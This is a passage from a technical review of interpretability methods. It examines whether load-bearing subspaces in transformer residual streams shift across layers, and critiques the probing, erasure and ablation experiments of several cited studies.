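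The K − 1 limit is restrictive when a task has few answers. A choice between two names has one readout direction, and a choice among the twelve months has at most eleven, even though the stream may have thousands of dimensions. The limit excludes nothing over a whole vocabulary such as GPT-2 small's, which has 50,257 tokens, because the model's stream has only 768 dimensions.

For a task with few answers, the load-bearing subspace after the last block is therefore known from the weights, up to effects of scale. Any network that depended on a different subspace earlier must show a shift. For example, the network in the first section that multiplies two bits needs two directions at the input and only one at the end. We would learn nothing about how it computes the product from finding that its load-bearing subspace changes by the last layer. Information with no bearing on the next token can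 remain in the final stream, but the network can also merge belief states that lead to the same prediction. That possibility matters in the hidden Markov experiments discussed later.

### No later block and no other position

The stream leaving the last block at one token position affects only the logits at that position, because no attention layer remains to move information to other positions. If the model answers at the last token, then after the last block, ablating any subspace at an earlier token has no effect on the answer. The last block's attention reads the streams at earlier positions as they enter the block, so whatever the block adds at those positions doesn't affect the answer either. Ablation damage at an earlier token must therefore fall to zero by the end of the network, whether or not the information there changes direction.

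The effect reverses at the answer position, where late subspaces look more important than early ones because no later block can repair the damage.

Both effects appear in a steering experiment on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked the models which month comes a given number of months after another. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, they could change the answer by shifting the stream at the starting month's token toward its average for a different month, or by doing the same at the interval's token. In roughly the last third, they could change it by shifting the stream at the last token toward its average for prompts with a different predicted month.

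Haim and McNamee interpret the result as a transition from processing the context to forming the prediction. The result does locate the depth at which the input tokens stop mattering. But the two interventions differ in position as well as direction, so attention could produce the same pattern by moving information to the last token without changing the subspace that holds it. Also, the vector added in the late intervention is a difference between groups of prompts that the model answers differently. Near the output, such a difference must have a component along the readout directions, so some of the intervention's success there follows from how the experimenters choose the vector.

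### Other changes near the output

The stream usually gets longer as blocks add to it. If a block's output is perpendicular to the stream, the squared lengths add:

|h after the block|² = |h before it|² + |block output|²

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that block outputs are approximately perpendicular to the stream at all depths in eight language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. If every block wrote a vector as long as the embedding, the stream would be three times its original length after eight blocks. Adding another perpendicular vector of that length would turn the embedding by 45° but the stream after eight blocks by only 18°. Because each block normalizes the stream before reading it, the later intervention would have a weaker effect even on a block that reads exactly the same direction.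 Scaling the added vector to the natural difference between inputs at each layer makes steering interventions easier to compare across layers.

The residual stream often grows faster near the last layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the length of MLP outputs in 16 models from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that it rises toward the final layers. A subspace that these late outputs fill will contain more of the stream's length, so an ordinary random control is too weak.

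Principal components can be misleading here too. In the example above, if the e4 component varied strongly between prompts, it would be the first principal component of the final stream, even though it doesn't affect which answer the model gives. Real streams often have a single direction with extreme variance. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, removed the highest-variance dimension before comparing layers because it can dominate the covariance. If that direction appears or disappears near the output, the leading components will change even if the directions that carry the answer stay the same.

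Some late neurons adjust the prediction without carrying the variable under study. Lad and colleagues classify MLP neurons by how their output weights affect the logits. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few tokens. Prediction neurons become common around the middle of the network and peak at about 85% of its depth, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. Ablating a subspace that receives output from suppression neurons could let unrelated tokens rise above all the valid answers. Accuracy over the full vocabulary would then fall even if the K answers stayed in the same order. A neuron that writes along a direction like e4 can also rescale every logit difference without favoring any answer, which changes the loss and the model's confidence.

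The last confound comes from software. Jiang found that in the library code for GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, the last entry in the list of hidden states is the stream after the final normalization, while the other entries are unnormalized. An ablation normally changes the last block's output before that normalization. A researcher who fits a direction to the last entry and removes it from the block's output is therefore working with two different vectors, and the code does not warn about the mismatch.

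Such a mismatch can create a shift by itself. If two coordinates have gains of 1 and 4, normalization turns a difference along (1, 1) into one along (1, 4), 31° away. Jiang reports that a comparison of subspaces at the last layer of a 12-layer Pythia model was invalid for this reason, and that rewording the conclusion could not fix it. The solution was to record the stream directly after each block and intervene on that same tensor throughout.

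### When the stream turns toward the output

Several studies have measured how closely the residual stream at each layer resembles the input token or the prediction. Most of them don't intervene on the stream, so they show at which layers the prediction can be read, but not which directions the model depends on. They still help us judge how much change to expect near the output of any language model.

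*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* supports a late transition from representing the current token to predicting the next one. It uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate residual stream, skipping the remaining blocks. The study counted how often the five highest-scoring tokens included the current token or the next one over 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the switch comes around layer 17. Cosine similarity measures show comparable changes in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, at different depths. The change is gradual, and tokens within one sequence can switch at different layers.

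The logit lens recognizes a prediction only once it lies along the directions that the unembedding reads. Lombardo and colleagues avoided this limitation by training a correction for each layer:

corrected stream = h + Ah + b

Here A is a matrix and b a vector, chosen so that the final normalization and unembedding turn the corrected stream into the model's actual output distribution. With this correction, the top token after the first layer matched the model's final top token at about 20% of positions, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The plain logit lens showed almost nothing until late in the network. Much of the late switch in Gemma may therefore be a change in the coordinates of an earlier prediction, although the two studies used different models.

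To measure how the relevant subspace moves, they also took the k directions of the stream on which A acts most strongly at each layer, which they call the predictive readout subspace, and computed the mean cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces at neighboring layers. This similarity rises over the first 20% of the depth, stays nearly level for 59%, and declines over the last 21%. In the last part, blocks write large updates confined to relatively few dimensions, and these updates align the prediction with the unembedding. In deeper models, the middle part is longer, while the last part takes up a nearly constant number of layers. In a 32-layer model, 21% of the depth is six or seven layers. If the last part took up as many layers in a 12-layer model, it would occupy more than half of the depth.

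The decline in similarity is weaker evidence of a late shift than it appears. A describes the correction a layer still needs, which is zero at the output. As A shrinks, its strongest directions depend more on training noise, and the similarity score ignores A's size. Neighboring subspaces could therefore look less alike even if the prediction stopped changing. The boundary-finding procedure also selects one boundary in each half of the network, so it will always report a late phase.

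Chang and Bergen found a large change at the opposite end of the network. They looked for the smallest set of weights that predicts the next token from the current token alone, with all other weights except the embeddings and normalization parameters set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model, and the largest share lay in the first layer's MLP. Deleting these weights from the full model left it repeating a single frequent token, whereas deleting the same number of random weights, distributed in the same way over the network, had almost no effect on its loss.

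To measure how the stream changes, they used 128,000 tokens to fit two linear maps from each layer, one to the input embeddings and one to the final layer. They then recorded the median angle by which each map rotates the activations. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the rotation back to the input embeddings from 0° to 56.2° and reduced the rotation to the final layer from 70.5° to 46.3°. In Pythia 160M, the small set of weights alone reduced the rotation to the final layer from 68.5° to 34.5°.

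These figures show that, at least by this measure, the transition is not confined to the late layers, though part of it could still happen there. GPT-2 large completes about a third of its rotation toward the output in the first of its 36 layers, leaving 46.3° for the other 35. The studies also use different reference points, since Chang and Bergen fit a map to the final stream while the logit lens compares the stream with fixed token vectors.

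A training experiment in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* gives a similarly mixed picture, since discarding old content seems to help a little at both the first and last layers. In 12-layer models with 150 million parameters, the researchers multiplied the incoming stream at a single layer by a factor below 1, so that less of the old content survived. Doing this at the first layer consistently improved validation loss. When the model learned where to apply the factor, the factor ended up at the final layer, and accuracy on four text datasets rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

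A change between the embedding and the first block may be as uninformative as one near the output. Lad and colleagues propose that the first layer extends the embedding by converting token vectors into the form that the rest of the network uses. Deleting that layer, or swapping it with the second, was catastrophic in every model they tested. Across all the layers they deleted or swapped, models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. The middle layers were the most robust. The last layers were also sensitive, and in some models swapping the final two was nearly as harmful as disturbing the first.

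From this profile and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference. The model first joins neighboring tokens into words and names. It then builds features from the context, turns these into candidate predictions, and finally suppresses unlikely candidates. The sensitivity of the last layers fits the final stage, but the lack of repair would also produce it. Neuron and logit-lens measurements give the stages some independent support. They treat the stages as overlapping tendencies across many tokens, and the model may process individual tokens differently.

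### A prediction direction far from the main variance

Guda's *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* studies 18 models from 7 to 120 billion parameters. It defines the prediction direction as the unembedding vector of the token that the model finally predicts, and removes the residual stream's component along that direction. It then divides what remains into three subspaces. D contains the directions that vary most between prompts, S contains the next most variable group, and F, which is much larger, contains the rest. In ten instruction-tuned models, D has an effective dimension of only about four on short questions with one-token answers.

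Averaged over depth, the prediction direction lies 84–87° from the main axes of variance, so a subspace built from the leading principal components will mostly miss the direction of the winning token. These angles are weaker evidence that training keeps the prediction direction away from those axes, because chance would also make them nearly perpendicular. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a random direction lies about 88° from a 4-dimensional subspace and about 84° from a 50-dimensional one.

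At the final layer, the subspace of principal components turns toward the prediction direction. On the short questions, the angle between them falls from an average of 83.8° to about 73°, which raises the share of the prediction direction's squared length inside the subspace from about 1% to about 9%. The turn is small on the other two prompt sets, which call for longer continuations and have final angles of 81–82°.

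In a summary of the work, Guda describes rotating the D component once, at an early layer, by more than 90° from its original orientation. In the dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the component had returned to within about a degree of that orientation by the penultimate layer. A single early intervention on these directions therefore seems harmless.

Guda therefore scrambled the chosen directions at every generated token, at about 70% of the depth. Scrambling D changed the first token on 64% of prompts, and the text diverged at token 1.17 on average. The average was 5.63 for S and 22.86 for 12 random directions, though Guda notes that the random control is imperfect. Guda did all the scrambling at one depth, so the experiment can't show that any subspace takes over from another.

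D is perpendicular to the winning token's vector, yet scrambling it changes the next token. This may be because later blocks read D, but D may also affect the answer directly. As the derivation of the readout directions shows, the outcome depends on the differences between the winner's vector and its competitors' vectors, so a direction perpendicular to the winner's vector can still raise or lower a competitor's score. In the two-answer example, (1, −3, 0, 0) is perpendicular to w₁. Removing the stream's component along it leaves w₁·h at 10 and lowers w₂·h from 0 to −5. To exclude direct effects on the answer, an experimenter has to remove all K − 1 differences, not just the predicted token's vector.

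### A handoff layer that owed its advantage to depth

*Geometric Evolution Maps* shows how easily a researcher can mistake an effect of depth for a special stage in the computation. The study takes sentences that express a concept, such as negation or urgency, and matched sentences that do not, and tracks the difference between the two groups' average streams across layers. It divides the network into zones around the layers where the groups are farthest apart relative to their spread. It calls the first layer after each zone the handoff layer, on the theory that the concept's direction has finished rotating by then. This is a narrower claim than a handoff between subspaces as defined earlier, because it doesn't require the content of one subspace to be computed from another.

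The concept directions rotate within a zone. The directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine of 0.285, compared with 0.970 for two estimates at the same layer from separate halves of the data. The study made the same-layer comparison only where the concept was clearest, so some of the gap may come from noisier estimates at the start of the zone.

To test whether handoff layers were better places to intervene, the study removed the concept direction at those layers in one run and at the peak of each zone in another. It then measured how far apart the two groups of sentences remained at the final layer. Removal at the handoff layers reduced this separation more in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model (69.2%). A test on the models' individual rates gave p = 0.0013. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the settled direction is special.

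But a handoff layer always comes at least as late as its peak. An ablation there leaves fewer blocks to rebuild the concept before the final measurement. The study's second version (August 2026) compared handoff layers with control layers at matched depth, chosen without regard to where the rotation ended. The advantage nearly vanished, with handoff layers winning in 263 of the 493 cases (53.3%, p = 0.456). Repeating the analysis with different sets of models and ways of averaging gave p < 0.05 in one case out of eight, and the study does not treat that result as established.

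The ablations were specific to the concept: removing its direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. This comparison can't reveal the problem with depth, because the handoff and peak interventions both use concept directions. It also measures the separation of activations rather than the accuracy of the model's answers, so it does not show that the direction is load-bearing.

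The last layer also inflates the study's average cosine between the direction at the end of a zone and the direction at the handoff layer. A zone that extends to the end of the network has no layer after it, so the final layer serves as its own handoff layer and the cosine is exactly 1. This applies to 493 of the 1,091 zones (45.2%). The average is 0.906 with these zones included, which suggests a stable direction, and 0.828 without them.

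### Controls for a claim of late takeover

The first requirement is to compare the early and late subspaces at the same layer, so that the same number of blocks follows each ablation, and then to repeat the comparison at the other layer. If the late subspace takes over from the early one, removing the early subspace should do more damage than removing the late one at the early layer, and less at the late layer. It is not enough to show that removing the late subspace late does more damage than removing the early subspace early, because an early ablation leaves more blocks that could repair the damage.

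The late subspace should also keep its effect after the readout directions are removed from it. To test this, the experimenter replaces Q, the basis of the late subspace, with a basis for the column space of (I − RRᵀ)Q, where R has orthonormal columns that span the readout directions, and repeats the intervention. The readout directions must account for the gains of the final normalization and, for LayerNorm, the subtraction of the mean. If removing the remaining subspace before the last block still impairs the model more than a matched random control, later blocks probably use something in it besides the finished answer.

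A negative result is harder to interpret because a network may store an intermediate value along a readout direction and read it several blocks later. Removing the readout directions would hide this role. After the last block, however, the remaining subspace can affect the choice only through the scale, so testing there is a useful check that the experimenter has computed R correctly.

Holding the final scale at its value from the intact run isolates that effect. In the LayerNorm variant of the two-answer example, removing e4 reversed the answer because s fell from 5 to 3. With s held at 5, the difference stays at −0.5 and answer 2 still wins. The experimenter should report results with and without the fixed scale, because the model uses the changed scale when it runs normally. Earlier blocks also normalize the stream, so an intervention before the end may require fixing their scales too.

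Finally, the late subspace should be load-bearing at a point before the last block, where another block can still read it. Direct effects can remain, because anything along the readout directions can pass straight through the last block to the unembedding, so the test works best when those directions are also removed. The test is limited in the smallest models, since a two-layer transformer has only one point between blocks and a one-layer transformer has none.

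## Brackets, parity and permutations in small transformers

Formal languages are convenient for studying load-bearing subspaces because a short program can compute the correct intermediate values at every token. Jiang used them to test whether small models depend on the variables that a probe can read, as did Sharma and colleagues. Jiang found that erasing the information a probe can read destroys performance, but Sharma and colleagues found that deleting the directions from which they read bracket depth and distance has little effect. Neither study compared load-bearing subspaces across layers, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether those subspaces shift.

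### Three running results

Jiang trained models to output a running result at every token. In the parity task, the tokens are bits and the result is whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so the outputs for 1, 0, 1, 1 should be 1, 1, 0, 1. In the S3 task, each token rearranges three objects, and the model outputs which of the six possible arrangements has resulted. One token swaps the first two objects, and the other moves the first object to the end. The order of the tokens matters, because starting from ABC, swapping and then moving gives ACB, while the reverse order gives CBA. The bracket task uses two types of bracket, and the result is the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

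The transformers have four layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and about 830,000 parameters. Jiang trained them on 50,000 sequences of 40 tokens, with four random seeds per task. Jiang also ran the same tests on recurrent networks and on Mamba, an architecture that updates a hidden state instead of using attention. The table below shows how well a linear probe reads the correct result from the transformers' residual stream after each layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

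| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| S3 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Bracket depth | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Depth is readable so early because it equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. One attention layer can compute this from an average over earlier tokens, and Jiang found that all four heads in the first layer compute nearly the same average. Parity and S3 take more layers to become readable, and individual parity transformers vary widely, with probe scores at layer 2 between 0.27 and 0.95. Because each layer has its own probe, a score that rises across layers could come from a fixed direction that gets cleaner or from a direction that changes at every block.

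### Why deleting one probe direction settles little

A common test of whether a model uses a variable is to fit a probe for it, delete the probe's direction during a run, and see whether accuracy falls. Jiang objects that this deletion leaves the variable in place. In the bracket transformer, deleting one direction after layer 0 reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a probe refitted to the altered stream still scored 100%. Across all tasks and architectures, the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 trained models.

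In Jiang's example of a variable stored twice, h = (y, y), deleting the coordinate that a probe reads does not show whether the model depends on y. Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate. If the later layers also read the first, the deletion makes the model fail although y is still available in the second. If the later layers read the second, the model still succeeds, although it may depend on y completely.

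Scaling the activations before fitting a probe can make matters worse. Jiang divides every coordinate by its standard deviation, fits the probe, then converts its direction back to the original units, which gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. Take h = (y, 10y). After scaling, the two coordinates are equal, so a regularized probe weights them equally. Converted back, its direction is (1, 0.1), and deleting that direction turns (y, 10y) into about (−0.98y, 9.80y). Nearly all of the signal survives, whereas deleting (1, 10) would leave nothing. To guard against this, Jiang measures the variance of the activations along each probe direction and disregards single-direction results where it is less than three times that of a random direction.

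Parity is most readable after layer 3, the last layer. If the output head is a single matrix, as usual, deleting its one readout direction must destroy the choice between the two answers, by the argument in the previous section. Jiang reports in the main text that deleting the probe direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on parity and S3. If that figure is right, the probe found a direction that the output head hardly uses. But an appendix gives a 32% drop for the parity transformer, and Jiang does not reconcile the two numbers. The refitting argument holds with either number, but it is less certain for parity that deleting a single direction is harmless while larger deletions are destructive.

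### Erasing everything that a linear probe can read

Jiang replaces the single deletion with INLP, which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction until a new probe does no better than chance. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced INLP, repeats the step because a new classifier can often still recover the variable from other directions after one projection. Jiang caps the number of directions at 100, then deletes the subspace they span while the model runs. The control deletes a random subspace of the same dimension. The losses below are shares of the model's above-chance accuracy, averaged over the four transformers for each task.

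| Task | Layer | Directions removed | Probe accuracy left (chance) | Loss after 32 directions: probe / random | Loss after all directions: probe / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 52% / 0% | 95% / 0.1% |
| S3 | 3 | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 49% / 0.4% | 97% / 3.9% |
| Bracket depth | 0 | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 83% / 3.8% | 93% / 59% |

Each row covers only one layer, the first at which the variable becomes readable. For bracket depth, the 32-direction column is the informative one, because removing even 100 random directions does damage. An appendix cites this table for a loss of 87.8% against 1.0% in the bracket transformer, but those figures match neither pair of columns. The losses shown are averages, and they vary widely across seeds. When 32 directions are removed, the parity loss has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

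The large losses on parity and S3 confirm that the erasure removed the answer, but they couldn't have shown which directions the model used to compute it. A linear output head is itself a linear probe on the normalized stream, so once no linear probe can read the answer after the last block, the model can hardly output it, apart from effects of scale.

The random control is also easy to pass at this site. Deleting 96 random directions out of 128 leaves on average a quarter of the difference between the two parity logits, with its sign unchanged, and the sign alone determines the parity answer. Depth is a harder test because eleven answers have to stay in the right order and three more blocks have to process the damaged stream. The bracket result at 32 directions is therefore Jiang's best evidence that a readable subspace inside a transformer is load-bearing.

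The stopping rule raises a further doubt about depth. Jiang's chance level is 1 in 11, but a predictor that uses only the position in the sequence is right 24% of the time. If the erasure continues until probe accuracy falls to 1 in 11, it must also remove information about position. Accuracy may never fall that far, since always guessing the most common depth beats 1 in 11 unless all depths are equally common. This could be why every architecture reached the limit of 100 directions on this task.

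### Can a 96-dimensional subspace shift?

A transformer probably doesn't need 96 dimensions to store parity, which is one bit. *LEACE* (2023) proves that some linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes' mean activations differ. Deleting the directions that separate the class means is therefore enough to stop every linear classifier from doing so. K classes have at most K − 1 such directions, or at most one for parity, five for S3 and ten for depth.

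INLP removes more because the direction that best reads a variable may not be the direction in which the class means differ. Suppose the stream is (y + n, n), where y is ±1 and n is independent, zero-mean noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise. Projecting out its direction, (1, −1), leaves ½y + n in both coordinates, so a new probe can still do better than chance. Projecting out the new probe's direction then removes the rest of the plane, including n, which another part of the model may need. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so deleting only the first coordinate would have removed y and kept n.

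Experiments on other models suggest that the difference is large. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference of class means hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed grammatical labels from the pretrained language model BERT. For syntactic dependency labels, INLP's 779 projections cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but 779 random projections cut it further, to 4.7%. Forty-one projections based on class means reduced it to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random ones. The class-mean method and LEACE lowered accuracy more than their random controls for all three kinds of label tested, while INLP did so for only one.

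On parity and S3, Jiang's controls are much cleaner than that, so the erased subspaces do contain something the model depends on. But the figure of 96 depends on the search as much as on the model. Nobody appears to have run the smaller erasures on these transformers. These erasures might also fall short at an early layer, because equal class means stop only linear classifiers, and a later MLP could recover y from the nonlinear traces that remain.

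Subspaces this large are nearly useless for detecting a shift because even random ones overlap heavily. If the parity direction turned by 90° between two layers, the subspace erased at each layer could easily contain both the old and new directions. A comparison would then show high overlap and full transfer despite the turn. With 32 directions, the expected overlap between random subspaces is 0.25 and they need not share any dimensions, so a comparison could be informative. The K − 1 directions between class means would be even better, provided that deleting them impairs the model.

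Jiang applies the erasure at only one layer per task, so the data can't support such a comparison. Jiang notes that erasing at every layer would at least make the damage comparable across layers.

### The layer sweep in Pythia

Jiang did test every layer of some larger pretrained models after fine-tuning them on the same tasks. According to the abstract, the layer where a variable is most readable differs from the layer where deleting it does most damage in every pretrained model. However, the sweep behind this claim used single-direction ablation, the method Jiang argues against, instead of erasure. Jiang acknowledges this in the body of the paper and interprets the sweep as measuring how fragile each layer's linear format is.

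For bracket depth, the probe is most accurate at a later layer than the one where deleting its direction does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, which has layers 0 to 11, the probe is most accurate at layer 11, where deleting its direction removes 19% of above-chance accuracy. The largest loss, 30%, occurs at layer 7. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, probe accuracy peaks at layer 22 and the loss peaks at layer 9. For parity and S3, probe accuracy and the loss both peak at layer 11 in Pythia-160M, but the losses there are only 3.6% for parity and 1.7% for S3.

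Even the bracket result for Pythia-160M depends on how one chooses the most readable layer. The probe is at or near its ceiling from layer 6 onward, so its peak at layer 11 is nearly tied with other layers in that range. Jiang recommends taking the first layer within half a percentage point of the maximum in such cases. That rule selects a layer from 6 to 10, depending on the seed, a range that includes layer 7. The damage at layer 7 also has a standard deviation of 19 points across seeds.

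In Pythia-160M, Jiang erased up to 256 of 768 directions at one layer per trained model, again the first readable layer. Parity lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 2% for random subspaces. Bracket depth lost 92%, compared with 42% for random subspaces.

Even if a probe reads bracket depth best at one layer and ablation does the most damage at another, that wouldn't show that the subspace shifts. Suppose one fixed direction carries bracket depth through the whole network, and later blocks add a redundant copy. A probe would then read depth best near the end, while ablating a single direction would do the most damage before the copy appears. Jiang fits a new direction at every layer, so the sweep can't distinguish this case from one in which the direction changes.

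### Depth in a two-layer transformer

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how bracket depth moves through a network. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters on sequences with three types of bracket. The model outputs the current depth, the current token and whether the sequence has been valid so far.

According to McCann, one attention head in the first layer computes the average of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the average is 1/3. The first MLP in effect multiplies this average by the number of tokens, which gives a depth of 1 in this example, and converts the result into a code with one value for each possible depth. The second layer's MLP then cleans up this code. Deleting the counting head raised the loss by 23, more than deleting any of the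 other seven heads.

If this is right, the network replaces an average with a depth code, which would be a handoff inside the first layer. The clean-up in the second layer could write to the same directions or to new ones. McCann assigned these roles by inspecting the weights and by regression on known features, but didn't delete or patch the subspaces of the stream that hold the average and the two codes. The written specification isn't an independent check either, because it is the trained network with labels attached.

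McCann's main result is further evidence that separately trained networks have no common frame. Anyone who repeats such a comparison over several seeds therefore has to compute the angles between layers within each network before averaging them.

### When the model has to match brackets

Sharma and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent unmatched opener, called the top of the stack. The models have two layers with one attention head each and residual streams of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. Accuracy here is measured on closing brackets at least ten positions after their openers, and the base models reached 98.2–100%.

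They probed the stream after the second layer for depth, distance and the type of bracket at the top of the stack. The probe for bracket type was 100% accurate. Depth is the number of open brackets, as in Jiang's task. It was moderately readable in the 64-dimensional base model, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, and more readable on harder versions of the task. Distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that the nesting defines, and its probe is a linear map under which the straight-line distance between the two tokens' streams should match it. Distance was barely readable, with a correlation of 0.35 and larger squared errors than a constant guess would have had.

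Removing the distance subspace gave the following losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dimensions removed (of 64) | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

In every row, deleting the random subspace does more damage than deleting the distance subspace, so the distance subspace is not load-bearing at that site by the definition used here. Removing the depth direction had no effect on the harder versions of the task either. Some of the damage from deleting the random subspace may come from losing constant offsets, since the deletion is a zero ablation.

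How much these null results show depends on where the ablation was applied. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes to the final block's output, and they say the random control acts in the same layer as the ablation, but not which layer that is. If they also ablated after the final block, distance and depth could affect the answer only through the readout directions or the scale. A model might use depth to find the matching opener but no longer need it once it has computed the answer, and an ablation after the final block would miss that earlier use.

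### The same directions in queries and keys

Sharma and colleagues also intervened earlier in the computation, on the second layer's queries and keys. An attention head multiplies the stream at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the stream at each earlier position by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, which determines how strongly the head attends to that position. They mapped the probe-aligned directions through W_Q and W_K, removed the resulting directions from the queries and keys, and measured how much attention still went to the top of the stack, which normally receives over 98%.

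Attention to the top of the stack fell by 78 percentage points when they removed 8 dimensions, by 82 with 16 and by 89 with 32. Removing 8 dimensions of the distance subspace from the residual stream had lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. They conclude that attention probably uses the geometry that the probes detect.

The two experiments differ in more than location. One measures accuracy and the other attention. The query and key experiment has no reported random control, although the residual-stream experiment shows how much damage random deletions can do in these models. A rough calculation can stand in for one. Uniform attention would give each position about 1.3%, which corresponds to about 77 positions. If the top of the stack receives 98.5% and the other 76 positions have equal scores, its score exceeds theirs by about 8.5. Removing r random dimensions from a 64-dimensional query,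 and another r from the key, multiplies this gap on average by

(1 − r/64)²

Removing 8 random dimensions should shrink the gap to 6.5 and lower attention by only 9 points. Removing 16 should lower it by 37 points, and removing 32 by 89, which is exactly the measured loss. The result at 32 dimensions is therefore no evidence that the probe directions are special. The argument depends on the result at 8 dimensions, where the measured loss is much larger than random removal should produce.

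Removing a direction from the query also takes away more than removing its source from the stream. Suppose W_Q sends e1 to (1, 0) and e2 to (1, 1), and the stream is e1 + e2, so the query is (2, 1). Deleting e1 from the stream leaves (1, 1), e2's full contribution to the query. Deleting (1, 0) from the query leaves (0, 1), which also removes the first component of e2's contribution. Some of the lost attention may therefore have depended on stream directions that the probes never selected.

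### Two verdicts on readable variables

Jiang's criticism applies to most of the null results in the bracket-matching study. Sharma and colleagues don't report refitting a probe after the deletion, so depth or distance could still have been readable from the remaining directions. In effect, they reply with the table above, where removing the probe subspace did less damage than removing a random one, even at 32 dimensions. This is good evidence against a special role for those directions at that site. It doesn't show that the model can work without distance, because distance may have survived the deletion.

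The criticism applies most strongly to the third quantity, the top of the stack. Sharma and colleagues also removed the stack-top direction from the residual stream. This had a much smaller effect than blocking attention to the opening bracket, so they concluded that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But their patching experiment restored every correct answer by inserting the stream at the closing bracket after the second layer's attention, so the stream must contain the bracket type at that point. Distinguishing 20 types can take up to 19 readout directions, and deleting one of them leaves most of the distinctions intact. Jiang tested transformers that had to report the top of the stack with only two bracket types, where the answer is a single bit. Deleting one probe direction at the most sensitive layer removed 72% and 95% of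 above-chance accuracy on two versions of that task.

The results on depth don't really conflict, because the models were trained to output different things. Jiang's bracket models have to output depth, so removing it must hurt their performance. The models of Sharma and colleagues have to output a bracket type, so depth can matter only as a step in computing that type. Jiang's control shows how strongly the training target matters. On identical bracket sequences, the top of the stack could be read with 96% accuracy by layer 2 in transformers trained to report it. In those trained to report depth, accuracy never got above 55%, barely better than guessing between two types.

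Jiang's experiments establish load-bearing subspaces at single layers but don't follow any of them to another layer, so they don't show whether these subspaces shift. The bracket-matching study comes closer to testing this. The second layer could use depth to find the top of the stack, which is the most recent opener at the current depth. After "([{}" the depth is 2, the last opener at depth 2 is "[", and the model should close with "]". A network that works this way needs depth before the second layer's attention and bracket type after it, so its load-bearing subspace would shift from one to the other. The 8-dimensional query and key result is consistent with this account, as is the lack of any effect from removing depth at the output, but both results are also consistent with other accounts.

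A direct test would fit small subspaces for depth and bracket type to the residual stream before and after the second layer's attention, remove each subspace at both points, and compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing random subspaces. These models apply LayerNorm after each addition to the stream, which rescales its coordinates between the two points, so any comparison of the subspaces' angles would have to correct for this. The test would also have to locate the retrieval step separately in each network, because one of the additional seeds reached similar accuracy by matching brackets in the first layer's attention. Averaging over seeds at fixed layers would have mixed the two solutions.

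## Which layers stay load-bearing in arithmetic and board tasks

The bracket and parity experiments intervened at only a few layers, so they couldn't show the layer at which a model stops depending on a given part of the residual stream. Experiments on base conversion and Sudoku cover nearly every layer. In both, the intermediate content matters earlier than one would expect if a separate subspace took over near the output. But neither tests whether a subspace found at one layer has a causal effect at another.

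### Cutting one route through a base-conversion model

The base-conversion models of Darade and Thorat, familiar from the first section, write the digit at position D of N in base B as a two-digit decimal number. For N = 255 and B = 16, the answer is 15 at positions 0 and 1, because 255 = 15·16 + 15, and 00 at position 2. In general the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula suggests a computation in stages, which finds B^D, then the quotient N/B^D, then rounds it and takes the remainder. Three 10-layer models, trained from different seeds, answered 99.83% of held-out cases correctly on average.

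The probe results fit these stages. At the token that holds the value of D (the D token), probes read B^D perfectly after layer 0 and the quotient best after layer 2. They read the final answer best at the output positions after layer 9, the last layer. From these results alone, one would expect the D token to compute the quotient and the output positions to collect it afterwards.

To test this, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to the D token at selected layers. They set the attention score to −10⁹ before the softmax, so the D token got zero weight and the other weights still summed to 1. They didn't change any other attention, and the D token's own stream developed as usual. Each layer's attention reads the stream from the previous layer, so the middle column below shows what the output positions could still read.

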